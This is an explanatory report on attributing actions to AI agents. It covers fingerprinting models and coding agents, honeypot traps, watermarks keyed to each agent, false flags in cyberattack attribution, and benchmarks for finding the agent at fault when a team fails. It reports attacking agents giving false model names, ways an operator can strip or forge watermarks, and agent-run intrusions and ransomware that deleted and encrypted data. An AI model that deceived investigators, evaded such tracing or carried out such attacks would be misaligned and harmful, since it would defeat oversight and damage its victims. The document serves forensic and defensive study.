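Coding agents leave more evidence because they publish their work. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, studied 33,580 pull requests (proposed code changes) from five coding agents. A classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2 per cent. The clearest sign of OpenAI's Codex was multi-line commit messages, the notes that accompany a change. Some coding tools also insert text that identifies them. Because an operator can easily delete this text, *AgenTag* (2026) removes it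 before comparing agents.

The order of an agent's steps can also help identify it. Two agents may make the same correct repair, but one reads the tests before editing the code while the other edits first and tests later. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes LIDAR, a method that identifies a coding agent's model from such sequences. LIDAR gives each agent specially designed tasks, so it suits a customer who wants to check which model a vendor is really supplying. It is less useful to the victim of an attack, who cannot set tasks for the attacker's agent.

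### Traps that make an attacker write

A victim can, however, control what the attacker finds. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract intruders. One decoy offers passwords and keys, but releases them only after the agent names its model and writes several short entries for an operator's log, which provide a sample of its prose.

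The classifier breaks this prose into sequences of two to five characters and counts how often each occurs, giving more weight to rarer ones. It then picks the known model whose average is closest to the result. To add a new model, the defender records a few of its attacks and computes their average, without retraining the classifier.

Agents often gave their model's real name, but in about a third of runs they gave at least one false name. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be a 2024 version of Claude. Pasquini and colleagues ignored the names that agents often gave falsely and took the first valid name left, which was correct in 89 per cent of runs. With the prose as a fallback, they identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of runs on two of the traps. When they told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the prose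 still helped to identify the models.

Identifying the harness required a different kind of trap, because the harness has little effect on what an agent writes. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model. Hermes Agent, for instance, shows it only the first six and last four characters of a key, with dots in between. If the decoy hands out a key and the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version, that is a clue to which harness it uses. The decoy can also leave a request unanswered and measure how long the harness waits before giving up. In a test with four harnesses, such probes identified the right one in 92 per cent of runs.

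### How much does a match prove?

A high accuracy can give a misleading impression when there are many candidates. Suppose a test catches 97 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the innocent. An investigator applies it to 1,000 runs, one of which is guilty. On average the test flags 0.97 guilty runs and 999 × 0.03 = 29.97 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged run is guilty is:

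0.97 / (0.97 + 29.97) = 0.031

The probability that an agent flagged by the test is guilty is about 3 per cent. The test is still useful, because it raises that probability from 0.1 per cent and reduces 1,000 candidates to about 31. But an investigator who reported a 97 per cent chance of guilt would commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

The same problem arises in identifying which model an agent runs on. Of the roughly 700 participants in the attack on Hugging Face, about 35 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 665 ran on the internal model. If METR had had no record of which model produced each transcript and had used this test to find the GPT-5.6 Sol runs, it would have correctly flagged about 34 of them. It would also have flagged about 20 runs on the internal model, so more than a third of the flags would have been wrong.

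Sun and colleagues' figure of 97.1 per cent is the share of correct answers when five models are equally common and the right one is always among them. It does not carry over to cases where one model is much more common than the others, or where the real author may be a model that nobody has tested.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. If another test with the same error rates also flags the run, the probability of guilt rises from 3 to about 51 per cent:

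0.97² / (0.97² + 999 × 0.03²) = 0.51

Two tests of writing style would seldom be independent, though. If an innocent run's writing resembles the guilty run's because they use the same model, both tests are likely to flag the innocent run.

### Identical copies

Runs of the same model share a passive fingerprint because the fingerprint comes from training and they all use the same trained network. If they also use the same harness, their timing and tool use will usually be similar. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would classify two agents with the same underlying system and decision process as one agent.

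Sun and colleagues had one model answer the same prompts under different sampling settings, which control how it chooses among likely words, and trained a classifier to tell pairs of settings apart. Its accuracy was between 50 and 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Two runs with the same settings, which the study did not compare, should be even harder to tell apart.

In the Hugging Face case, even a perfect test for the internal model would have narrowed METR's 1,196 transcripts only to 1,074.

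Copies of a model can become distinguishable if their instructions differ. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) studied 145,090 posts and comments from simulated users with different personas. A classifier picked the right persona out of 43 for 32.6 per cent of the texts, compared with 2.3 per cent for guessing. It also worked on text from a single model, and was right 50.8 per cent of the time for Google's Gemma. This approach would help distinguish the three agents that shared a database login, because their instructions differ even if their model is the same, but not a hundred runs that all have the database agent's instructions.

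If each run has a different task, their tasks can distinguish them. An agent that keeps asking about a particular piece of software is probably working on it, although the agent may be asking on behalf of another.

What a run has read is often better evidence than its style. If an anonymous message mentions a temporary file with a long random name that only run 19 had seen, the likelihood ratio in favour of run 19 is enormous, because another run would have had almost no chance of guessing the name. The ratio falls sharply once run 19 posts the name where other runs can read it, so this kind of evidence is soon lost when agents pool their discoveries, as those in the July attack did. An investigator also needs some record of what each run had read.

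### Watermarks keyed to each agent

Operators can tell identical copies of an agent apart by giving each copy its own watermark. A language model writes one token at a time, after scoring every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next. A watermark changes these scores slightly according to a secret key. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can detect the resulting pattern.

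Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, use a different key for each agent in a team. Their method, implicit execution tracing, is meant for cases in which several agents have written parts of a text and the logs and names have been lost. The key fixes a pattern, which is a list of numbers with one for each position in the vocabulary. Before each token, the key and the last few tokens together determine a shuffle of the vocabulary, so that each token gets a new position. The system then adjusts the scores:

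new score = old score + κ × pattern value at the token's new position

κ is a small number that sets the strength of the mark. The model chooses its next token from the adjusted scores in the usual way. Because the shuffle changes with the preceding words, the mark does not consistently favour any particular word.

The detector reads the mark by taking each token in the finished text, repeating the shuffle under every agent's key and looking up the pattern value at the token's position. Under the real author's key, the tokens land on high values more often than by chance, while high and low values roughly cancel out under the other keys. A single token provides almost no evidence of authorship, so the detector averages the values over a window that slides along the text.

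Suppose the planning agent wrote the first 1,000 tokens of a report and the database agent wrote the rest. With a window of 400 tokens, the averages might look like this:

| Tokens in window | Planning agent | Database agent | Storage agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| 801–1,200 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1,001–1,400 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.29 |

The lead is the gap between the highest average and the second highest. It shrinks near the handover because the window then contains text by both agents. To locate the handover, the detector compares the lead *z* at each position with its average *z̄* over the segment and keeps a running total of the differences:

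*C*ₜ = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)

It places a boundary where this total is furthest from zero, provided the distance exceeds a threshold. It then starts again from that point. When it has divided the whole text, it assigns each segment to the agent whose key scores highest there.

Nian and colleagues tested the watermark on teams of four to six agents that passed work along in different arrangements. It assigned 94 to 96 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that attributed the same text without using the watermark scored 19 to 32 per cent, about the same as guessing. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 80 to 84 per cent, so the agents' texts differed even without the watermark. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders barely changed the watermark's accuracy.

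Knowing which agent wrote each passage is not enough to identify the agent whose mistake ruined a task. The researchers removed the agents' names from records of failed tasks, used the marks to restore them, and tested three automated methods for finding the agent at fault. The methods identified the right agent in only 22 to 26 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent or fewer without the marks.

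If every run had its own key, the same method could in principle distinguish identical copies, but it would need longer passages. Suppose each pattern value is either +1 or −1 and the average under the real author's key is 0.30. Over 50 tokens, the average under a wrong key varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14. With 999 wrong keys, the highest wrong-key average would typically be about 0.46, well above the real author's. Over 400 tokens, that maximum would typically be only about 0.16, so the right run would usually have the highest average.

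Many harmful acts involve far less text than that. The command that deleted the customer records may have been a dozen tokens long, and most of those tokens had to be exact for the command to work. A watermark has little effect when only one token will work. It also identifies the agent that composed a message, even when a different agent copied the message word for word and posted it.

The greatest limitation of watermarking is that it requires everyone to cooperate. Only someone who controls how the model chooses its tokens can add the watermark, so a company that rents a model would usually need the vendor to do it. The investigator then needs the keys. This could work within one company, or among several that have agreed to it in advance, and an unmarked passage would then suggest that an outsider wrote it. A stranger who runs an open model can leave the watermark out or have an unmarked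 model rewrite the text. Anyone who obtains an agent's key can also forge its watermark.

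## How can planted evidence mislead, and what does cyber-attack attribution teach?

A false flag is evidence planted to make investigators blame someone else. According to The Cipher Brief, the term comes from naval warfare, in which ships raised another nation's flag to confuse the enemy. An agent that gives a false model name does much the same thing. Investigators who trace cyberattacks to governments have the most experience with such tricks, and they have argued for years about how much to trust their findings.

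### Is attribution possible at all?

Many officials and scholars once thought attributing a cyberattack was nearly impossible. Attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, so the trail often ends at a machine whose owner knows nothing about the attack. William Lynn, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus generally doesn't. NSI's *Deterrence in Cyberspace* (2019) quotes him and Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, who warned against applying ideas about deterrence where identifying the attacker is often the main problem.

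In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of degree. They divide the work into three layers. At the technical layer, analysts study how the attackers got in and what their code did. At the operational layer, they combine this with other information, such as the political situation, and compare explanations of what kind of attacker could have done it. At the strategic layer, they consider who is responsible and why. Answers usually become less certain with each layer, because code seldom reveals a motive.

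Rid and Buchanan describe a 2014 investigation that traced computer intrusions to a government. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, noticed the nickname "cpyy" in several related intrusions. Registration data connected the nickname to a person called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office". Details in the pictures led Hartley to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, although they note that security companies disagree about how strong such personal links are as evidence.

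Governments can often take attribution further than companies because they have other sources. After intruders broke into US military and research networks in the late 1990s, American investigators supplemented the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human informants and even old aerial images of suspected buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to Russia with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

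In *Tipping the Scales* (2015), Jon Lindsay argued that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise. He reasoned that an attack on a valuable target takes more preparation, which gives the attackers more chances to make a mistake, and that the victim has more reason to pay for a thorough investigation. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a good example. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges and probably some of the same machines to test it on, which only a few governments could have obtained. But a government that can build something like Stuxnet can also hide its tracks better than most criminals, so high stakes do not always make attribution easier.

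Optimism about attribution has grown. Nye (2015) wrote that attribution is often good enough for deterrence, and Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* reports that investigators have attributed much of the significant cyber activity. A success rate is hard to calculate because nobody can count the attacks that victims never noticed or the attributions that were wrong.

### Grouping intrusions

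Analysts rarely identify an attacker from one intrusion. They first group intrusions that seem to be the work of the same people, using three main kinds of similarity:

- **Infrastructure.** Attackers often reuse servers and domain names because new ones cost time and money.
- **Tools.** Researchers were reasonably certain that Stuxnet's authors also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared important code that was not widely available.
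- **Habits.** In 2014, US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers whose servers contacted their malware only during Shanghai business hours and went quiet at lunchtime.

Each kind of similarity can mislead even if nobody has planted anything. The security company FireEye found that some suppliers provide the same software to several groups, so a shared tool may point to a common supplier. Security companies also use different criteria for grouping intrusions, so one company may identify a single group where another identifies two.

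Analysts usually give a group a label long before they know who its members are. Kaspersky, a Moscow-based security company, used the name "Hades" for whoever attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. The label means only that certain intrusions belong together. Connecting the group to a government takes separate evidence, and if that connection is wrong, analysts will probably blame the same government for every later intrusion they add to the group.

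### What "high confidence" means

Analysts who publish an attribution often state how confident they are. In US intelligence assessments, "high confidence" generally means the judgement rests on good information from several sources, but it is still not certain. "Low confidence" means the information is scant, questionable or hard to piece together.

Confidence is different from probability. The US intelligence directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. An analyst could think it likely that a certain group carried out an attack but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on a single informant. A private company may use the same words without defining them, which makes its claims harder to interpret.

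### The forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled thousands of computers that supported the Games. It shut down display screens and Wi-Fi, and visitors could not print their tickets. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

Within days, security companies had found similarities to the work of several unrelated attackers. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that Cisco's research group Talos noted techniques resembling those of NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017, and that another company, Intezer, found links to Chinese groups. Some of the code also resembled code used by Lazarus, a group that most analysts connect to North Korea. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) suggested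 on 14 February that this odd mixture might be a false flag.

Kaspersky then found what looked like proof of a link to Lazarus. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs add a hidden record called the Rich header. It lists the tools used, their versions and how many components each produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware, and it matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection.

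Some of Kaspersky's researchers were still suspicious, because other details did not fit. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and kept them out of the code. Olympic Destroyer included its password, "123", in the code. North Korea also had no obvious motive to attack the Games, since Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony.

The researchers therefore compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. As Kaspersky explains, the header listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when those tools came out, and it had start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers also built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, and its header was completely different. They concluded that someone had copied the header from the Lazarus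 malware.

A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. It was timestamped shortly after the attack began, it lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting down computers, and its header appeared to be genuine. Kaspersky thinks the attackers made this version in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header.

Proving that the evidence was forged did not show who had forged it. Kaspersky considered whether Lazarus might have framed itself so that researchers would dismiss the evidence, but thought this unlikely. The attackers had also used internet services favoured by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but somebody could have been framing Sofacy too. Cisco Talos also found the evidence contradictory and questioned whether anyone should attribute attacks based on software alone.

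Unnamed US officials had already blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accused Russia of trying to make North Korea look responsible, according to a February 2018 *Washington Post* story covered by CyberScoop. Kaspersky dismissed such stories as rumours because nobody could verify them.

The public evidence came more than two years later, in October 2020, when a US grand jury charged six GRU officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). Two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, allegedly developed parts of Olympic Destroyer. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment also accuses the attackers of making the code look like Lazarus's.

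The indictment relies on much more than code. The U.S. Department of Justice cites Russia's suspension from the Games on 5 December 2017 over doping as a motive, although the attackers had begun preparing phishing emails a month earlier. It alleges that one officer, while targeting the Games' timekeeping companies, created email accounts through infrastructure the attackers also used for Olympic Destroyer. Shortly after the malware struck, the attackers allegedly used a server in Moscow to look for news about one of these companies. The indictment also describes officers drafting emails a day or two before sending them, which suggests investigators had access to some of the attackers' accounts or machines. No court has tested these accusations at trial.

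### How cheaply could someone fake each clue?

The lesson for investigators is to ask how much it would cost someone else to fake each clue. A clue can be extremely rare and still be weak evidence if it is easy to copy. When forgery is possible, the likelihood ratio has two terms in the denominator:

likelihood ratio = P(clue if the suspect did it) / (P(coincidence) + P(forgery))

Both probabilities in the denominator assume that someone else did it. Suppose Lazarus malware always has a certain header, and another attacker's malware has a one-in-a-million chance of having it by coincidence. Without forgery, the ratio is a million. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that another attacker would copy the header, the ratio falls to about 1 / 0.02 = 50. Even if coincidence were a thousand times less likely, the ratio would still be about 50.

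Once investigators prove that the header was forged, it becomes evidence that Lazarus was not involved, because Lazarus had the least reason to frame itself.

Some clues cost far more to fake than others:

| Clue | What a forger would need |
|---|---|
| Names, slang or comments in code | A text editor |
| Working hours | A schedule |
| A public hacking tool | A download |
| A Rich header | A sample of the other group's malware and knowledge of the header |
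| Code that only one group has | A copy of that group's source code |
| A server from an earlier attack | Control of that server |
| Private messages between the attackers | Control of their accounts, or a long staged conversation |

Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky told ITPro that, to the company's knowledge, nobody had previously used this kind of evidence for attribution, and that the attackers had predicted someone would find it. Even an obscure clue can therefore be planted. This forgery was exposed because it was inconsistent with the rest of the program. A forger who plants one clue has to make everything else agree with it, which gets harder as investigators find more evidence.

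Forgers also benefit from choosing a culprit that investigators already suspect. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* presents a mathematical model with several potential attackers and a defender who sees only an unreliable signal of which one attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender becomes more likely to blame it for any attack. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they become more aggressive too. For example, the economist Sandeep Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* that if the United States is quick to suspect Russia, it becomes safer for China or even France to attack. Investigators can legitimately raise the prior odds of a suspect's guilt because of its record, but other attackers who know that record can use it to shift blame.

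### How much evidence should an accuser publish?

A government may have strong evidence and publish almost none of it. In November 2014, attackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures and leaked its internal files. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December. It cited code that resembled earlier North Korean malware, overlaps in internet addresses, and similarities to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media companies. It said it could not share everything because it had to protect its sources and methods.

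Many security researchers were unconvinced. Attackers can copy code and use other people's servers. The company Norse suspected a group that included a former Sony employee. The FBI's director, James Comey, replied in January 2015 that the attackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their real addresses, which only North Koreans used. Such evidence would be much harder to fake, but the FBI did not publish the data outsiders needed to check his claim.

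In 2018, US prosecutors published a long criminal complaint linking a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, to the Sony attack through email and social media accounts. A U.S. Secret Service (2021) announcement of later charges describes Park and two others as members of North Korean military intelligence. The sceptics were probably wrong about who attacked Sony, but they had good reason to find the evidence published in 2014 inadequate.

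The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argued in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020) that international law should require governments to support public accusations with enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate them. Finlay and Payne point out in *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* that a state is legally responsible for a cyberattack only if the act is attributable to it. Without published evidence, other countries have to decide largely on trust whether to support sanctions or retaliation. Publishing evidence also makes mistakes easier to find. Several companies figured out how Stuxnet worked by analysing different parts of its code and publishing what they found.

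The main objection to publishing evidence is that it can destroy the source the evidence came from. If a government reveals that it read an attacker's email, the attacker will stop using that account. Rid and Buchanan write that the operators of a spying campaign called Careto shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it, and that a Chinese group's known activity stopped for 41 days after the company Mandiant exposed it in 2013. The 41-day interruption helped the group's targets, but investigators temporarily lost sight of the group. Publication also shows other attackers which mistakes to avoid and which habits to imitate.

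This objection is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than others. Publishing an intercepted conversation may expose an informant, but the attackers already know their own malware, and the victims have copies. A government could publish the malware and server addresses while withholding the intercepts. However, the evidence it can safely release is often the easiest to fake, as in the Sony case. Under Eichensehr's standard, a government would therefore sometimes have to choose between losing a source and making no public accusation.

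Secrecy also makes false flags more effective. The Cipher Brief suggests that a false flag may be meant mainly to make the public doubt intelligence agencies' conclusions, rather than to deceive the agencies, which have other sources. Even if an agency recognizes a forged clue, the clue can still create public doubt if the agency cannot explain how it knows the clue is forged.

### When an AI agent carries out the attack

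When AI agents may be involved in an attack, investigators can easily confuse the question of whether an AI carried it out with the question of whose AI it was. In July 2026, for instance, Hugging Face could tell that agents had attacked it before it knew they were OpenAI's.

Anthropic was in a better position when it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), because the attackers had used its own model, Claude, and it had their accounts and conversations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. It assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002.

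Critics questioned both findings. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are the server addresses and file signatures that other companies use to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else.

Anthropic's logs are direct evidence that Claude issued the commands, although the 80 to 90 per cent figure depends on how one measures the work. They are much less direct evidence of the Chinese state's involvement, because an account may have a false name or a stolen password. Anthropic did not publish the evidence that led it to China, or the indicators other companies would need to check whether the servers belonged to a group they were already tracking. Anthropic may well be right about China, but readers have to take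 that finding largely on trust.

The security company Sysdig had no such logs when it investigated an attack in 2026 that it named JadePuffer. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and then into a company's database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The attacker never saved the encryption key, so paying would not have recovered the data.

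The attacker's code was full of comments explaining each step, including why certain databases were the most valuable to delete. People seldom annotate commands they will use only once, but language models do so by default. The comments are therefore good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model ran the attack, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the code. IBM made only the narrower claim about Slopoly, a program from another ransomware attack. According to VPNCentral's *IBM links likely AI-generated Slopoly malware to Interlock ransomware attack*, IBM judged from similar signs that AI had probably written the program, but did not claim to know which model.

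Speed is better evidence that an agent ran the JadePuffer attack. At 19:34:36, the attacker failed to log in to an administrator account it had just created. Thirty-one seconds later, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account, fixed how it had stored the password and recreated the account. The next login worked. A person could slow down to imitate an agent's mistakes but could hardly diagnose and fix them this fast, especially over more than 600 separate pieces of code. Someone could have scripted a few failures and repairs in advance, but that would take a lot of work for little benefit.

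Sysdig also reports that the attacker read text planted on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This is evidence against an ordinary scanning program but not against a person. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note appears as an example in Bitcoin documentation but is also a working wallet, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data, or the operator may have supplied it.

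Together, the evidence makes it very likely that an agent did most of the work, but it does not identify the model and provides almost no information about the operator. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) quotes the company's Aaron Walton, who points out that a person still directed the model, and argues that this person is ultimately accountable.

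Agents also weaken some of the methods analysts use to group intrusions. A habit of writing long comments or retrying failed steps in a certain way may come from the model, so two strangers who use the same model could look like one group, as they would to a style classifier. An agent can work through the night, which makes working hours less informative. Skill is also a poorer guide to whether a government was involved, because an operator can now get much of it from an agent. Operators still need servers, accounts and a way to collect money, and investigators may learn more about who the operators are from these.

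Sysdig relied on one such link when the same Langflow server was attacked again after Sysdig's first report. This time the attacker used a purpose-built program that encrypted AI models and training data. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) attributes both attacks to the same operator, mainly because the ransom notes gave the same email address. Sysdig had already published that address, so anyone could have copied it. But an imitator who copied it would have directed victims to someone else, so their aim must have been to cause damage or frame the first attacker rather than to collect a ransom.

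Both attacks also came from the same internet address. Sysdig treats this as weaker evidence than the email address, but it would be harder to fake, because an imitator would need to control that machine or share it with the first attacker. The same operator was probably behind both attacks, though Sysdig does not identify the operator or the model the agent used.

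## How well can AI find the agent at fault in a failed team?

An operator that runs its own team of agents usually has transcripts showing which agent took each step, but it still has to work out whose mistake caused a failure. Reading long transcripts is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. In automated failure attribution, a model reads the log of a failed task and names the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. On the most widely used test, the better systems of late 2026 name the right agent about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, and the right step about a third to half of the time.

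### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the task and defined its target, the decisive error. This is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace that step with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change in response. If the new run is τ(*i*, *t*), the mistake is decisive when:

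Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the definition selects the one with the smallest *t*.

Suppose a customer asks a team of three agents what 12 chairs will cost with delivery. Each chair costs £40 and delivery costs £20, so the right answer is £500. The planner has instructions to check the date of every price before answering.

| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting it save the task? |
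|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the researcher for the price of a chair | No mistake to correct |
| 2 | Researcher | Misspells the shop's name and finds nothing | No, it finds the shop at step 3 anyway |
| 3 | Researcher | Reports last year's price, £45 | Yes |
| 4 | Planner | Asks the accountant for the total | No mistake to correct |
| 5 | Accountant | Correctly works out 12 × 45 + 20 = 560 | No mistake to correct |
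| 6 | Planner | Answers £560 without checking the date | Yes |

Correcting either step 3 or step 6 would produce the right answer. Under the definition, the earlier step counts, so the researcher is at fault rather than the accountant, even though the wrong total first appears in the accountant's message.

The original definition is loosely worded. Zhang and colleagues write that the steps after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that meant repairing every later mistake, even the misspelling at step 2 would be decisive. In later papers, the run generally continues from the correction without further repairs, as in the table.

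### Who&When and its labels

To test models on this task, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 agent systems, all answering questions that require research on the web or in files. An algorithm assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have 5 to 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, and have up to 130 steps.

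Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log. Each expert marked between 15 and 30 per cent of their own labels as uncertain. They then voted on one another's uncertain cases, still disagreed about some, and settled those by discussion. In the last round, each expert checked another's labels.

Their written guidelines do not quite match the formal definition. Under the guidelines, annotators choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, then find the step, and "allow for some subjectivity". An annotator who thought the planner's skipped check was worse than the researcher's old price could therefore choose step 6, although the formula gives step 3. Annotators had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

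*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark paper, measures disagreement between annotators more precisely. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before the annotators discussed their answers, alpha was 0.72 for which agent was at fault and 0.64 for which step. Experts who read the same log often disagree about where the team went wrong, so some model answers scored as errors on these benchmarks may be defensible.

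### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the error. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it noticed, or repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the error. The scores below are for GPT-4o, averaged over short and long logs and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
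|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than guessing when it had to name the step. On logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

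The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. An engineer deciding which agent to improve could use that result, even though the individual verdicts were unreliable.

### What later methods added

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. If a log shows only that an accountant agent used a price of £45, a reader cannot tell whether the agent misread the price or received the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures from such logs. They collected 220 new failures from three systems, with each agent's full input, settings and exchanges with tools.

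A model that could search the complete traces named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. With outputs alone, the same method named the right agent in 54 per cent of cases and the right step in 17 per cent. Letting the model re-run part of the task to test its diagnoses raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3 per cent but barely changed its accuracy on agents. In all these tests, the model had the correct answer to the task.

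In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model flag a few suspicious steps, then reread the whole log with those steps marked. In the best version, the model looks for agents that exceed their authority or keep repeating a command. On Who&When, this raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 16.6 to 33.3 per cent on short logs and from 8.8 to 27.8 per cent on long ones when it was not given the correct answers.

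Sun and colleagues also tried flagging steps at random, which scored 31.8 per cent on short logs and 14.8 per cent on long ones. The choice of steps therefore made a large difference only on long logs. On short ones, almost any set of flags worked, perhaps because flagging gave the model fewer options to consider.

**Dependency graphs.** *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first draws a graph of how steps depend on one another. The model adds an arrow from one step to a later one only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then uses the graph to pick a likely culprit and simulates how correcting each neighbouring step would change the final answer.

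DCFA identified the step at fault in an average of 32.7 per cent of cases across six models and both parts of Who&When, compared with 24.5 per cent for the best rival method tested. Most of the gain came from the graph. The simulated corrections added only 2.7 points and increased the running time from about 32 to 300 seconds. The method also uses the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have.

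In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace back from the wrong final answer through the steps that supplied its information. A model then works forward, marking where an error enters and where agents pass it on or correct it. A separate search finds loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. The model narrows the candidates to at most four and assesses which repair would have saved the task.

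This method, which was not given the correct answers, scored 50.0 per cent at finding the step at fault on short logs and 32.8 per cent on long ones. The best earlier results in the paper's comparison were 45.6 and 29.3 per cent. The search for loops mattered most on short logs, where removing it cut the score to 33.3 per cent.

Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) found in *BLADE* that knowing which steps depend on which is not enough to identify the agent at fault. In one example, a program correctly reports that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. A dependency graph shows only that the agent used the program's output, so *BLADE* also checks whether the agent used it correctly.

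In their tests, dependency information alone gave mixed results, while checking the handovers between steps added 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four datasets. On 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a successor, Who&When Pro, the full method beat reading the whole log at once by 2.2 to 11.1 points, depending on the dataset.

### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o did in 2025, even with a simple prompt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on Who&When. The second paper also gave the model a graph of how the steps influenced one another.

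| Method | Model | Short logs: agent / step | Long logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, 2025 | GPT-4o | 51.1% / 13.5% | 53.4% / 3.5% |
| Simple prompt, Zheng and colleagues | Opus 5 | 66.7% / 50.8% | 82.1% / 35.7% |
| Whole log at once, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | Opus 5 | 67.2% / 46.4% | 50.0% / 22.4% |
| Influence graph, same paper | Opus 5 | 71.2% / 55.2% | 63.8% / 29.3% |
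| Error propagation, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 66.7% / 50.0% | 74.1% / 32.8% |

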